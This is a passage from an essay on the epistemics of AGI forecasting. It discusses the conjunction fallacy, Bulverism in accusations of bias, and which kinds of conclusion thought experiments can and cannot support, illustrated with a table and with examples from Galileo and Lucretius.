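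Tversky and Kahneman also found that fewer people made the mistake when the question was about a number of people instead of a percentage. Readers of *AI 2027* could similarly imagine 100 possible futures and ask how many contain AGI by 2030, and then how many of those contain the rest of the story.

### "You only doubt this because you project the present"

People who expect AGI soon sometimes accuse doubters of only projecting the present onto the future. The accusation may well be true, but a bias explains why someone holds a belief without showing that the belief is false. A nervous passenger may think her plane is unsafe only because she hates flying, but the plane could still have a cracked wing. In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis named this way of arguing "Bulverism" and insisted that we have to show that a man is wrong before we explain why.

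Pointing out a bias helps against a belief that has no other support. Suppose 95 percent of people would find the idea of AGI by 2039 absurd if it were not going to arrive by then, and 90 percent would find it absurd if it were. Someone who gives it a 20 percent chance on other evidence, and then notices that it sounds absurd to her, should lower her estimate only to about 19 percent. Her feeling is almost worthless as evidence, so she can ignore it, but doing so only returns her estimate to 20 percent and gives her no reason to raise it to 60.

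The accusation also doesn't refute the reasons doubters have given. If someone thinks AI won't prevent dementia by 2032 because the trials take too long, anyone who disagrees has to explain how the trials could be shorter.

Doubters can make the same kind of accusation in return. Many people who write about AGI have been imagining it for years, while Carroll's volunteers imagined an election only briefly. Some of these writers also work for companies that profit when investors expect AGI. Imagining the future also makes it easy to project the present onto it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that thought experiments often rest on common-sense ideas that science may overturn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that common sense was enough for Galileo when he imagined people walking about and tossing a ball below deck. He realised that they couldn't tell whether their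 ship was in port or sailing on a smooth sea, and physicists still accept the principle behind this. Common-sense ideas can therefore lead to new ones, but people can easily carry old assumptions into a thought experiment, as Newman seems to have done with his chief executive.

If both accusations are fair, neither side should rely on how plausible AGI feels. Both would do better to argue about evidence, for example, whether METR's results on tasks that a computer can check also apply to ordinary office work.

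### Which conclusions an exercise can support

A thought experiment can support the conclusions in the first four rows of this table on its own, but those in the last three rows need outside evidence.

| Conclusion | Example | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The case makes sense | A company could have no employees | Working through the case without finding a contradiction |
| One thing follows from another | If software does a whole job for $5 an hour, employers will rarely pay people more for the same work | Each step of the argument |
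| An argument has a hidden assumption | Newman's customers can switch at any time | Writing out the premises |
| It would be serious | Losing one's occupation for good would hurt more than "labour-market disruption" suggests | Picturing it, and asking people who have been through something similar |
| It is likely | AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2039 | Trends, the frequency of similar events, and forecasters' records |
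| It will happen at a certain time | Most offices will have no staff by 2035 | Measurements of how fast the causes are changing |
| It will happen in a certain way | A drug company will be the first to replace its chemists | Knowledge of particular companies, and often nothing before the event |

Cooper (2005), in *Thought Experiments*, explains how imagining a case could show that it makes sense. She thinks that in every thought experiment we answer a series of "what if" questions by adjusting our picture of the world. The case is possible if we can make all the adjustments without contradicting ourselves, and impossible if we can't. But we can miss a contradiction, as with Norton's motor, or see one that isn't there. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If it flies on, that wasn't the edge, and if it bounces back, something must lie beyond, so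 he concluded that space is infinite. He didn't consider that space could be finite and have no edge, just as a circle has a limited length but no end.

Feelings about an imagined case are less reliable than conclusions about whether it makes sense, because feelings depend on how the case is pictured. Carlsmith felt no fear of AI while the only image anyone had offered him was whirling knives. If someone already gives a catastrophe a 10 percent chance but behaves as if it were zero, a better picture may help her take her own estimate seriously. But if the picture raises her estimate to 30 percent without giving her any new reason, she has probably made the same mistake as Carroll's volunteers.

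A thought experiment can still change the probability someone gives to a claim if she had ruled it out for a bad reason. Suppose the office manager gave companies without employees no chance because she thought the idea made no sense. After working through an example and finding no contradiction, she has to give them some chance. She needs to find out what the software can do and what it costs to decide whether that chance is 1 percent or 60 percent.
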